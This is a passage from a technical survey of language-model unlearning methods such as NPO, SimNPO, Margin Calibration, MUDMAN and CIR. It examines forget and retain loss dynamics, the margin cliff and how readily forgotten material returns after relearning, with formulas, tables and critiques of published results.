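The learning-rate schedule could make the forget loss level off. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily after the first epoch of their TOFU runs, which would flatten any curve towards the end. The retain term could also be responsible, since its gradient can cancel what remains of the forget gradient. The optimiser makes both explanations harder to assess, because the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling may partly restore a forget gradient that has shrunk evenly across the forget set.

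### SimNPO responds to the level instead of the fall

NPO gives the same weight to two answers whose probabilities have fallen by the same factor, even if one was almost certain at first and is still likely while the other was improbable from the start.

SimNPO replaces the ratio with the answer's average token probability. Write $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ for the geometric mean over its $|y|$ tokens. With the margin $\gamma$ at zero, the gradient is

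$$\nabla_\theta L_f = \frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The weight now falls as the answer's current probability falls, whatever its initial probability was. Dividing by length also stops long answers from getting a larger total push just because they have more tokens. Fan and colleagues estimate that the number of steps NPO needs to unlearn an answer is inversely proportional to the answer's length, while SimNPO needs about the same number for every length. In their TOFU runs, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the forget answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

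One experiment tested the effect of memorisation by splitting TOFU's 5% forget set in two, training the original model on only one half, and then unlearning both halves together. NPO scored a forget quality of 0.00 on the half the model had learned and 0.47 on the half it had never seen. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both, and its utility was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO. These results call for some caution because, before any unlearning, the model already scored just 0.01 on the half it had never seen, where a value near 1 would be expected.

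An average forget loss would have hidden NPO's failure on the memorised half. *BalDRO* (2026) calls the general problem asynchronous forgetting, in which some examples remain intact after others have been forgotten. Logging the loss for each example, or at least the lowest tenth of the losses, would show whether a plateau includes answers whose loss has barely changed.

The evidence is mixed on whether SimNPO's gentler weighting protects the rest of the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO causes a stark loss of utility even with a retain term, and attributes this to the method's lack of a comparison with the original model. However, in Yin and colleagues' comparison of fourteen methods, SimNPO kept a utility of 0.59 on the smallest model, while NPO kept 0.30. Both objectives are bounded below by zero, but that doesn't limit how far the rest of the model can drift.

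### The weak push at the start

NPO's weight is 1 at the start, so NPO at first moves away from memorised answers as slowly as gradient ascent does. Fan and colleagues found that the weights stayed close to 1 through the first epoch, and that NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in these early epochs. NPO's protection therefore takes effect only after the memorised answers have already become somewhat less likely.

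Klochkov (2025) encountered the slow start in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*. The mean teacher is a slowly moving average of the model's past weights, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the teacher's. This favours changes that have little effect on general abilities. The procedure uses gradient descent with momentum, which does not rescale small gradients as Adam does. On MUSE's news task, gradient ascent and NPO had difficulty moving the loss from its starting value. Two epochs of training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, moved the model off its starting point, and the mean teacher then raised the forget loss with either objective.

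Klochkov's remedy is the negative log-unlikelihood loss. If $p$ is the correct token's probability,

$$\ell = -\log(1-p), \qquad \nabla \ell = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p$$

Gradient ascent pushes on the correct token's logit with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Multiplying this by $p/(1-p)$ changes the strength to $p$, which is largest while the model still gives the correct token a high probability. The following table gives the strength of the push for a one-token answer that starts at a probability of 0.99.

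| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | SimNPO, β = 2 | Negative log-unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.57 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 |

The forget loss curve for negative log-unlikelihood rises immediately and then levels off. The curve for NPO rises late and, on a one-token answer, keeps rising for a long time. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the objective, and two models can forget equally much even if their curves have different shapes.

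The same choice appears in models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) compares two ways of pulling such a model towards a fixed target distribution. One gives an update equal to the gap between current and target probabilities, so it acts strongly on memorised tokens. The other gives an update that vanishes wherever the model is very confident. *BLADE* (2026) deliberately makes the loss level off. Its loss raises the entropy of each forget token's distribution, and the gradient becomes exactly zero once the entropy reaches a set fraction of its maximum. A flat curve in such a run means that the tokens have passed this threshold.

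Fast early progress doesn't guarantee deeper forgetting. With AdamW, Klochkov's loss cut the model's score for reciting the news articles from 56.3 to 2.9, but its score for answering questions about them only fell from 64.2 to 58.4. A version of the mean teacher lowered the question score to 40.2, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also dropped from about 40% to 33%. Klochkov then fine-tuned this model on general instructions that were unlikely to contain the news, and the question score rose to 58.1 and MMLU to 40.8%. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of the general ability to answer questions.

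### Two measures, two verdicts

The obvious way to judge a plateau is to compare its level with the retrained reference's. Fan and colleagues report an average answer probability on TOFU's 5% split of 0.15 for the reference, 0.06 after NPO and 0.03 after SimNPO. Their table labels the column as one minus the probability, but the rows for unlearned models make sense only as plain probabilities, since gradient ascent would otherwise have perfect recall. By this measure, both methods forgot too much.

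Yin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by looking at a single position in each answer. Both conclusions can be right, because an answer mixes words that state the fact with words that any similar answer would contain. The reference model was trained on text about the other authors, so it still assigns high probability to "The author's full name is" and fails only on the name.

A ten-token answer might have nine such template tokens and one token that identifies the author. If the reference gives each template token a probability of 0.9 and the identifying token 0.003, and an unlearned model gives them 0.3 and 0.013, the geometric mean probability is 0.51 for the reference and 0.22 for the unlearned model. The unlearned model can look as if it has forgotten more because its average is lower, but that is due to damage to the template. It has kept some of the fact, since it is about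 four times as likely as the reference to produce the identifying token. The template figures are invented, but 0.003 and 0.013 are close to what Yin and colleagues measured for the reference and for NPO at the position they examined.

The published results come from different models and forget sets, so they don't show that both conclusions hold for a single checkpoint. Calculating both measures on the same checkpoint would take little compute.

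### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues compute the answer margin $m$, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely other token. They compute it only at the position where the model's next-token distribution has the highest entropy, because easy words dominate an average over all positions.

At a margin of 0, the correct token and its competitor are equally likely. At −2 the competitor is about seven times as likely, and at −4 about 55 times. Unlike the loss, the margin shows whether the correct token still ranks first. But it is measured at each model's most uncertain position, so two models' margins for the same answer may come from different words.

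The study covers fourteen methods on TOFU's 10% split. Three belong to the gradient family, including GradDiff and RMU. Nine are preference methods: NPO, SimNPO and seven versions of NPO hardened against relearning. The other two, UNDIAL and JensUn, train the model towards a chosen target distribution. Yin and colleagues applied each method to Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion weights, which gives 42 cases. These are some of the average margins:

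| Model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| GradDiff | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| Highest of the fourteen | −0.14 | +0.36 | +2.49 |

In 41 of the 42 cases, the margin stopped above the reference's. Yin and colleagues call this the margin cliff, and the distance to the reference the cliff gap. The one exception is GradDiff on the largest model, where the margin fell below the reference's only because unlearning ruined the model. Its answers about real authors and world facts had a word overlap of 0.09 or less with the correct answers.

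The pattern is less uniform than "narrow band" suggests. On the largest model, the margins of the methods that stopped above the reference span about six units, from −3.62 to +2.49. CRNPO, one of the hardened versions of NPO, has the highest margin, but it had hardly unlearned anything. On the smallest model it scored 0.89 on an average of four measures of how much forget material a model still produces, against 0.30 for NPO. A model that still produces its forget answers would be expected to have a higher margin than one that never saw them. Cases like NPO are more informative, because the answers have mostly disappeared but the margin is still about two units too high.

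The cliff also largely disappears on MUSE's news task. The reference's median margin there was −6.30, and eleven of thirteen methods ended within 1.1 of it. Yin and colleagues suggest that the margin discriminates less well on long news passages. TOFU's rigid question-and-answer format may also help create the cliff.

### Why training might stop there

Yin and colleagues explain the cliff by asking where a run can come to rest. The weights stop moving when the gradients of the forget objective and the retain loss cancel:

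$$\nabla L_f = -\lambda \nabla L_r$$

From there the argument has four steps.

1. For some objectives, the push on a forget token fades as its probability approaches zero. Yin and colleagues derive this for NPO and JensUn.
2. The retain loss resists. Forget and retain examples share words and phrasing, so lowering a forget token's logit also harms retained text. On TOFU, 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Yin and colleagues assume that this resistance keeps the average log-odds of the correct token, $\ell = \mathbb{E}[\log\frac{p}{1-p}]$, above some floor $\ell_\star$.
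3. The strongest competitor can't have more probability than the correct token leaves over, which is $1-p$. It follows that $m \ge \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ at every position, for any model.
4. Averaging over the forget set gives $m \ge \ell \ge \ell_\star$. If the floor lies above the reference's margin, so does the unlearned model's margin.

Only steps 3 and 4 are proved, and their proofs assume the floor. The fading push in step 1 makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. GradDiff, RMU and UNDIAL keep pushing however improbable the token becomes, so Yin and colleagues assume the floor for these methods without deriving a mechanism.

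Even for NPO, the mechanism is weaker than the wording suggests. The derived limit on the push is $2(p/p_0)^\beta$, where $p$ is the token's current probability and $p_0$ is its original probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit for a memorised token whose probability has fallen to 0.013 is about 1.3, which is more than gradient ascent could ever exert. If NPO's push has faded at that point, it is because the probability of the whole answer, including its template words, has fallen.

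Yin and colleagues measured $\ell$ on each finished model so that they didn't have to rely on the assumption. When $\ell$ exceeds the reference's margin, step 3 alone guarantees a positive cliff gap. This held in 34 of the 42 cases (nine on the smallest model, thirteen on the middle one and twelve on the largest). On the smallest model, for example, SimNPO has $\ell = -2.09$, above the reference margin of −4.01. NPO on the same model has $\ell = -4.30$, slightly below the reference margin, although its measured margin of −2.03 is well above it. In such cases the strongest competitor's probability is far below $1-p$, so the inequality is too loose to show whether the gap is positive.

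The certificate isn't needed to show that the gap is positive, because the forward pass that gives $\ell$ also gives the margin. Measuring the log-odds also doesn't show that the retain loss kept them from falling further, or that the run had reached a resting point. Yin and colleagues infer from their argument that longer training wouldn't help. Continuing a few runs at a constant learning rate, with different values of $\lambda$, would test that inference. Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight for NPO on TOFU's 10% split. Forget quality improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2 and worsened from 2 to 5, so the retain term affects where a run ends, but they didn't measure margins.

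### Does the margin predict recovery?

A high margin matters more if it predicts how easily the material returns. Yin and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune each model on 20 forget examples. They then tested the model on the remaining forget examples and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order.

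The correlation between the cliff gap and this score was 0.69 on the smallest model, 0.65 on the middle one and 0.45 on the largest. Rank correlations, which ignore the size of the differences, were higher at 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78. Each correlation includes both ordinary unlearned models and versions that Yin and colleagues had corrected to have very low margins, so the difference between the two groups could explain much of it. For the fourteen uncorrected 1B models alone, the correlation recomputed from the published figures is about 0.64, so the relation also holds within that group. But several of the fourteen are near-duplicates of NPO, and CRNPO contributes heavily to the correlation.

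The score also measures the final overlap rather than the amount regained, so a method that forgot little to begin with will have both a high margin and a high score after fine-tuning. The correlation therefore supports the margin as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that lowering the margin would remove the knowledge.

### Pushing the margin down

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) sets a target margin well above the reference's level. The method compares the correct token's logit with the combined weight of its $k$ strongest competitors, and ends the run once, at a large enough share of positions, the correct token no longer dominates. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang prove that if the correct token has at most a share $\rho$ of the total probability of itself and these competitors at $s$ positions, the model gives the exact text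 a probability of at most $\rho^s$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and sixteen such positions, that is below one in 65,000.

This rule saves computing time because it needs no separate evaluation of checkpoints. However, the guarantee covers only the exact wording. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of 0, whereas a margin of −4, around the reference's level on TOFU, would take a threshold of about 0.018.

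Yin and colleagues aim for the reference. Their correction, Margin Calibration, is a short round of further training on a model that another method has already unlearned. For each answer token it adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

where $m_\theta$ is the current margin, $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference's margin at the same token, and $\kappa = 5$ sets how sharply the penalty switches on. The push depends on the distance to the reference's margin, so it persists when the token's probability is already tiny. A second term keeps predictions on general instructions close to the reference's. The original method's own objective keeps running throughout.

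On the smallest model, ROUGE-L after relearning fell for all fourteen methods, and the average dropped from 0.41 to 0.18. Model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same evaluation code scored both versions. The paper's main table shows a larger drop, from 0.44, because its two sets of scores come from different evaluators.

The margins fell past the reference, ending on average 30.8 below it on the smallest model and 69.1 below it on the largest. A gap of 30.8 makes the competitor's advantage over the correct token more than twenty trillion times larger than in the reference. The penalty is one-sided, so it doesn't pull a margin back up.

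### Removal or damage

Several results suggest that the correction mostly replaces under-forgetting with damage. Fan and colleagues' retrained reference had a word overlap of 0.39 with the forget answers, while the corrected models score 0.18 even after training on 20 forget examples. The two figures come from different models and TOFU splits, but scoring so far below a model never trained on the forget answers suggests that the correction disrupted the models' answers. The comparison also casts doubt on the starting figure of 0.41 after relearning, which is barely above 0.39. Yin and colleagues don't report the reference's score after the same relearning, which would separate recovered knowledge from regained fluency.

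In one GradDiff example, the unlearned model gave a wrong name when asked for the name of a fictitious author. After relearning on other examples, it gave the right one, so the fact had clearly survived. The corrected model answered the same question with repeated punctuation. Relearning restored its fluent English but not the name, which is the best kind of evidence for the correction.

More relearning narrows the difference, however. With 100 examples instead of 20, the corrected NPO model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.31, while the uncorrected model's rose only from 0.35 to 0.36. Yin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can raise the margin, but the bound is roughly 50 to 120 times the measured rises. Before relearning, the margin was 91 below the reference for GradDiff and 4.0 below it for NPO, and the measured rises were 102 and 7.2. These measurements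 use different samples and positions, so the comparison is rough, but 20 examples may have been enough to raise the average margin back above the reference.

Twelve of the fourteen corrected models still fail TOFU's forget quality test, so they remain easy to tell apart from the reference. All fourteen failed before the correction. The two that now pass, RSNPO and CRNPO, have the smallest overshoots, with margins only 1.0 and 0.9 below the reference's. A model thus seems to behave more like the reference when its margin is close to the reference's than when it is far below it. RSNPO and CRNPO still have utilities of just 0.07 and 0.04.

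Larger models lose less general knowledge. At the smallest size, three of the fourteen corrected models fell to between 26% and 29% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At the two larger sizes, eleven of fourteen stayed within three percentage points of their score before the correction. JensUn was an exception, dropping from 67% to 24% at the largest size. The damage at the larger sizes is therefore often confined to material resembling TOFU, which still matters if the model was supposed to keep what it knew about the retained authors.

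A variant of the correction that needs no retrained reference raises further doubt about what causes the resistance to relearning. It takes its target margins from the original model. The unlearned model's margins are usually already below these targets, so the forget penalty is largely inactive. Average ROUGE-L after relearning still fell to 0.20, and utility fell to 0.07. For GradDiff and JensUn, ROUGE-L was lower than with the retrained reference as the target. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the methods' original objectives, which continue to run. Resistance to relearning evidently doesn't require the margin target, and continued training on an ordinary forget objective can produce it along with the loss of utility.

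Stopping the correction earlier doesn't reliably prevent the damage. When Yin and colleagues stopped it once the margin was 2, 5 or 10 below the reference, GradDiff's utility was zero each time. A more selective penalty helped some methods. They multiplied the penalty by $1 - p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability the reference gives the correct token, which removes most of the penalty on words the reference predicts anyway. NPO's utility rose from 0.21 to 0.29, and its score after relearning rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28. Part of NPO's damage had therefore come from penalizing ordinary words that carried no forgotten fact. GradDiff and SimNPO lost utility under the same change.

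## Reading the retain loss

The two parts of a GradDiff step often conflict, and a short calculation shows how much of that conflict appears in the retain loss.

### What one step does to both losses

Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. A GradDiff step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta(g_f - \lambda g_r)$. If the step is small, each loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that weight change:

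$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\,(g_r\cdot g_f - \lambda\|g_r\|^2), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{forget}} \approx \eta\,(\|g_f\|^2 - \lambda\, g_f\cdot g_r)$$

The product $g_r\cdot g_f$ appears in both formulas. When it is positive, forgetting damages the retained material, and protecting that material slows the forgetting. When it is zero, the two goals don't interact.

Suppose $\|g_f\| = 2$, $\|g_r\| = 0.5$ and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. The dot product is then 0.5, and $\|g_r\|^2$ is 0.25.

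| λ | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50η | +4.0η |
| 1 | +0.25η | +3.5η |
| 2 | 0 | +3.0η |
| 4 | −0.50η | +2.0η |
| 8 | −1.50η | 0 |
| 10 | −2.00η | −1.0η |

With the common setting $\lambda = 1$, the retain loss rises by 0.25η even though the retain term is active. Both losses move the right way only when $\lambda$ is between 2 and 8. If the cosine $c$ is positive, this window is

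$$\frac{\|g_f\|}{\|g_r\|}\,c \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{\|g_f\|}{\|g_r\|}\cdot\frac{1}{c}$$

The upper end is $1/c^2$ times the lower end, so the window narrows as the two gradients align. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured such cosines in a Llama 3 model with one billion weights. The weight updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine of 0.84, so the upper end is only 1.4 times the lower end. For more distant facts, the cosine was around 0.08, which gives a ratio above 150. Close neighbours of the forget set are therefore much harder to protect than unrelated knowledge.

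If $\lambda$ is above the window, the retain term undoes the forgetting. Sondej and Yang saw an abrupt reversal of this kind with Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes activations on forget text away from their original directions. A forget loss that falls back while the retain loss improves suggests that the retain term is undoing the forgetting.

The formulas assume plain gradient descent. An Adam step points in a different direction, but the dot product of $g_r$ with the actual weight change still gives the first-order effect on the retain loss.

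### Why the retain loss rises first

A well-trained model is near a minimum of its loss on text like the retain set, so $g_r$ is small at the start. The lower end of the window rises as $g_r$ shrinks. If $g_r$ were exactly zero, no value of $\lambda$ would affect the first step.

The retain term gains force only once the weights have moved. Along a single direction with curvature $h$, a displacement of $\delta$ raises the retain loss by $\frac12 h\delta^2$ and gives it a gradient of $h\delta$. If the forget push has a constant strength $g$, the two balance when $\lambda h\delta = g$, and by then the retain loss has risen by

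$$\frac{g^2}{2\lambda^2 h}$$

Doubling $\lambda$ cuts this rise to a quarter but doesn't remove it, so some early rise is normal in a GradDiff run. A retain loss that keeps rising with the forget loss is more worrying, because it means the balance point keeps moving. Gradient ascent causes this because its gradient grows as the model forgets. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, gradient ascent with a KL retain term still ended with a utility of zero on TOFU's 5% and 10% splits, for both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B.

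The retain loss can also fall from the first step if the retain set contains text that the model has not yet fitted closely, so that $g_r$ isn't small. The model is then learning the retain examples, and the falling loss is only weak evidence that it is keeping everything else.

### Cross-entropy or KL

The retain term is usually either cross-entropy, which is the retain loss itself, or a KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't go lower, so its gradient is exactly zero on the first step, whatever the retain text is.

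Later in the run, cross-entropy rewards the model for fitting the retain examples better than the original did, so the retain loss can drop below its starting value while predictions on other text get worse. KL doesn't reward this closer fit, and it also preserves the probabilities of plausible alternatives to the correct token. However, it requires the original model's predictions for every retain batch.

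*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compares both terms, with NPO as the forget objective, and adds a third that keeps activations close to their original values. Cross-entropy and KL both protected the retained data, and KL did so more strongly. The activation term behaved erratically. The paper recommends KL as the default. However, all three terms had a weight of 1, and their formulas are on different scales. For example, the KL formula sums over an answer's tokens, while the activation formula averages over them. Part of KL's advantage may therefore come from a larger effective $\lambda$.

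The learning rate can also determine the outcome of such comparisons. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient ascent with a KL term against RMU on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the KL method seemed to do nothing and RMU performed clearly better, but at $5\times10^{-5}$ the KL method performed much better than RMU.

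### The gradient effect over a run

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* measures the conflict with the gradient effect, or G-effect, which is the dot product of the gradient of the loss on some chosen data and the gradient of the objective the optimiser minimises. One step of gradient descent changes the loss on the chosen data by about $-\eta$ times the G-effect, so this loss rises when the G-effect is negative. For gradient ascent, the G-effect is $-\|g_f\|^2$ on the forget set and $-g_r\cdot g_f$ on retained data. The latter is the conflict term from above with its sign reversed. A good objective has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on everything else.

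The paper derives the measure by treating a whole run as one large step from the original weights, corrected by a matrix that depends on the curvature of the loss. It then drops the matrix by assuming its eigenvalues are nearly equal. Since the approximation fails once the weights move far, the paper recomputes the G-effect throughout the run. The G-effect still ignores curvature, which the paper lists as a drawback.

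The main measurements come from Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% split, over about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set was larger than the damage to retained data for roughly the first 20 steps. Between steps 20 and 40 both values fell sharply, with the forget-set effect reaching about $-3.5\times10^5$, and then returned towards zero. The earlier damage remained, and the return towards zero meant only that later steps added little to it.

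The timing of the plunge is more useful than its size. A value of $-3.5\times10^5$ corresponds to a forget gradient with a norm of about 590, if both gradients are averaged the same way. The paper's benchmark runs clip the gradient norm at 1, so the loss changes far less per step than you would expect from the raw dot product.

NPO's effects were much smaller than gradient ascent's, and with $\beta$ at 1 or 2 it had nearly converged by step 15. It mostly gave higher weights to forget examples that did little harm to retained data, but with $\beta = 1$, some of the most harmful examples still received weights between 0.4 and 0.6. RMU did about as much harm to retained data as to the forget set, and its results depended heavily on the chosen layer. None of the existing forget objectives protected retained data without a retain term. Even small negative effects matter because they accumulate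 over the steps.

### What a flat retain curve leaves out

Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on some other text the model should keep, which is not in the retain set. A GradDiff step changes that loss by

$$\Delta L_h \approx \eta\,(g_h\cdot g_f - \lambda\, g_h\cdot g_r)$$

The retain term protects the other text only to the extent that $g_h$ and $g_r$ point the same way. In the example above, $\lambda = 2$ keeps the retain loss flat, but if $g_h\cdot g_f = 0.5$ and $g_h\cdot g_r = 0.1$, the loss on the other text still rises by 0.3η at every step.

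*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) observed this in small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The researchers made a 20-million-weight model forget who employed certain people, and used the same question about other people as the retain set. Performance on the retain set, which the model rehearsed during unlearning, never dropped below 0.99. For people in neither set, the score for answering the same kind of question fell by 25%, and the score for completing their biographies by 10%.

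Sondej and Yang report a similar failure with GradDiff on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the retain set didn't reliably preserve the model's performance on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and often didn't even preserve it on held-out examples from the same source as the retain set.

A single summary score can also hide damage. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tested its confidence-weighted version of gradient ascent with a KL term on TOFU's 5% split. Llama-2-7B's utility barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64, but its extraction strength on 400 retained examples not used in unlearning fell from 0.83 to 0.47. Extraction strength is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest exactly, so the model had become much worse at reproducing answers it was supposed to keep.

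The retain score also depends on the format of the test. In Chew and colleagues' vision-language study, GradDiff raised one model's held-out retain score on text-only fill-in-the-blank questions from 65.8 to 87.5 but lowered it on classification questions about images from 72.3 to 48.5.

It is therefore worth tracking several other losses and scores alongside the retain loss:

- the loss on a held-out part of the retain set, to detect rehearsal;
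- the loss on close neighbours of the forget set, where the gradient conflict is greatest;
- the loss on general text from a different source;
- answers to questions in formats that the retain set doesn't use.

For any of these sets, a few measurements of $g_h\cdot g_f$ before the run would show which is most at risk.

### Repairing damage or avoiding it

GradDiff lets the forget term damage the model and relies on the retain term to repair it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the damage. They argue that pretraining has tuned the weights so finely that they are easy to disturb and hard to restore.

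Their main rule, Disruption Masking, compares two gradients for each weight. If $u_i$ is the gradient of the forget objective for weight $i$, and $g_{r,i}$ is the retain gradient for the same weight, the forget update changes that weight only when the two have the same sign. Under gradient ascent, $u = -g_f$, so the rule selects weights where the same change raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss. To first order, a masked step changes the retain loss by

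$$-\eta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{allowed}} |u_i|\,|g_{r,i}| \;\le\; 0$$

The retain loss can't rise in this approximation, because every term in the sum is positive or zero. This holds only for small steps and for the data used to compute $g_r$. It is also less reliable in a well-trained model, where $g_r$ is small and the sign of each component may depend mostly on the batch. MUDMAN therefore takes the signs from a running average of past retain gradients. About half of the weights pass the test, as one would expect if the two signs were nearly unrelated.

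MUDMAN also keeps training a copy of the model on the forget set, calculates the forget gradient on that copy, and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning leaves the relevant circuits dormant, so that gradients no longer reach them, and that the copy reactivates them. The method rescales the forget gradient to a constant length because it otherwise shrinks late in the run. Each cycle also includes an ordinary step on the retain data, so MUDMAN still relies partly on repair.

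The researchers tested three models with 14 million to about one billion weights. One task was to remove the ability to write Python while keeping ordinary English, and the other was to remove knowledge of molecular biology. They ran a separate automated search of hundreds of trials for each setup, and every trial ended with a fixed amount of relearning. In the Python task, they rejected any trial in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05. In the biology task, they allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point.

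Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. Removing the mask weakened the method the most, and the mask accounted for most of the lead over TAR. The other two parts clearly helped in the biology task but not in every Python setup. The comparison used a simplified TAR without its initial stage of adding noise to the model's representations, so it doesn't show that MUDMAN beats the complete method. They tested recovery only by fine-tuning. The method also worked less well on a tendency, cruelty, than on skills and knowledge, and the trained copy didn't help with cruelty.

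In a later paper, Sondej and Yang found a weakness in the mask. They unlearned the fact about Paris, used "The capital of Italy is Rome" to decide which weights to protect, and checked the damage to the fact about Madrid. With a mask on individual weights, the damage was 33% as large as the desired effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%. A weight update is the product of incoming activations and returning gradients, so damage appears in stripes along rows and columns. The affected weights within a stripe differ from fact to fact, so a mask on individual weights based on Rome misses some that matter for Madrid.

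The paper's own method, CIR, removes directions common across the training text from both the activations and the gradients before calculating an update. After a fine-tuning attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 80 times the best baseline's. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the baseline's reduction was at most 1.25 points, and a ratio to such a small number is hard to interpret.

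The paper's finding about the retain loss may matter more for reading a run. Across 50 runs, fine-tuning could reverse forgetting that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but forgetting from before that point survived. On a loss of 3, that rise is 0.003, which is invisible on most plots and far below the 0.05 that the MUDMAN trials allowed. Sondej and Yang attribute the pattern to shared representations. If unlearning suppresses a fact by breaking general concepts, any text that uses those concepts can repair them, and the fact returns. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so it may not carry over to another model or retain set. Still, such a small threshold is a good reason to plot the retain loss on its own scale instead of on the same axis as the forget loss.

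### Why some material goes faster

The same method can affect two forget sets very differently, partly because one appeared more often in training. Krishnan and colleagues repeated some people's biographies ten times as often as others' and then unlearned each group separately. Accuracy on questions about the forgotten people dropped below 20% in both cases, but the model's ability to complete their biographies fell about 20% further for the rare group. The pattern also held for real facts in OLMo-7B, a language model whose public training data let the researchers count how often each pair, such as a country and its capital, appeared together. The model forgot rare pairs faster and more completely than pairs that were at least 100 times as frequent.

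Frequent facts may start with probabilities closer to 1, where gradient ascent barely changes those probabilities. The model may also be able to retrieve frequent facts through more wordings, in which case a forget loss measured on one wording would overestimate how much of a frequent fact is gone.

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned language models on the same invented facts, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. Paraphrasing only the forget facts made them harder to unlearn without damaging the rest. Paraphrasing only the retain facts, or all the facts, made unlearning easier. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more orderly way, so a method can remove individual facts more cleanly. Three descriptions also give the model more text about each fact, so these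 results don't fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of frequency.

Text that mixes forget and retain facts was the hardest case. Wu and colleagues scored each run by the trade-off between forgetting and retention, where 0.5 means that the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate. When the training text gave each fact separately, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph combined several facts and the model had to forget only one, scores were close to 0.5 in all but one setting. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph helped, as did removing all the paragraph's facts together. The two-loss calculation would predict this pattern if mixed passages give the forget and retain facts nearly parallel gradients, though the study didn't measure the gradients.

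Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, offer a theory of such differences. They assume that the model fits every training example perfectly, so all the gradients are zero at the start and only the curvature of the loss matters. They then ask whether random batches of ascent and descent steps keep the weights near the original minimum or drive them away. The weights diverge if

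$$\eta\,\lambda_{\max}(D)\,\big[\alpha\, n_r s_f + (1-\alpha)\, n_f s_r\big] \;\ge\; \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(D)$ is the largest curvature of a weighted mix of the forget and retain losses, $n_f$ and $n_r$ are the sizes of the two sets, $B$ is the batch size, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the forget term. The factors $s_f = \sqrt{n_f/B - 1}$ and $s_r = \sqrt{n_r/B - 1}$ grow as each batch covers less of its set. The coherence $\sigma$ is high when different examples curve the loss in the same directions. High coherence raises the threshold because ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set largely cancel. If every batch contained all the data, $s_f$ and $s_r$ would be zero and the condition could not hold, because the theorem covers only escape through random sampling.

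The theory predicts that a model forgets an example more easily when it has memorised features unique to that example, such as noise, because these have little in common with other examples. Chang and Khanna tested this on image classifiers, including one with 18 layers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They added noise to the images, so that the model had to memorise more, and recorded the forget loss:

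| Step | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 400 | 1.44 | 2.39 | 5.51 |

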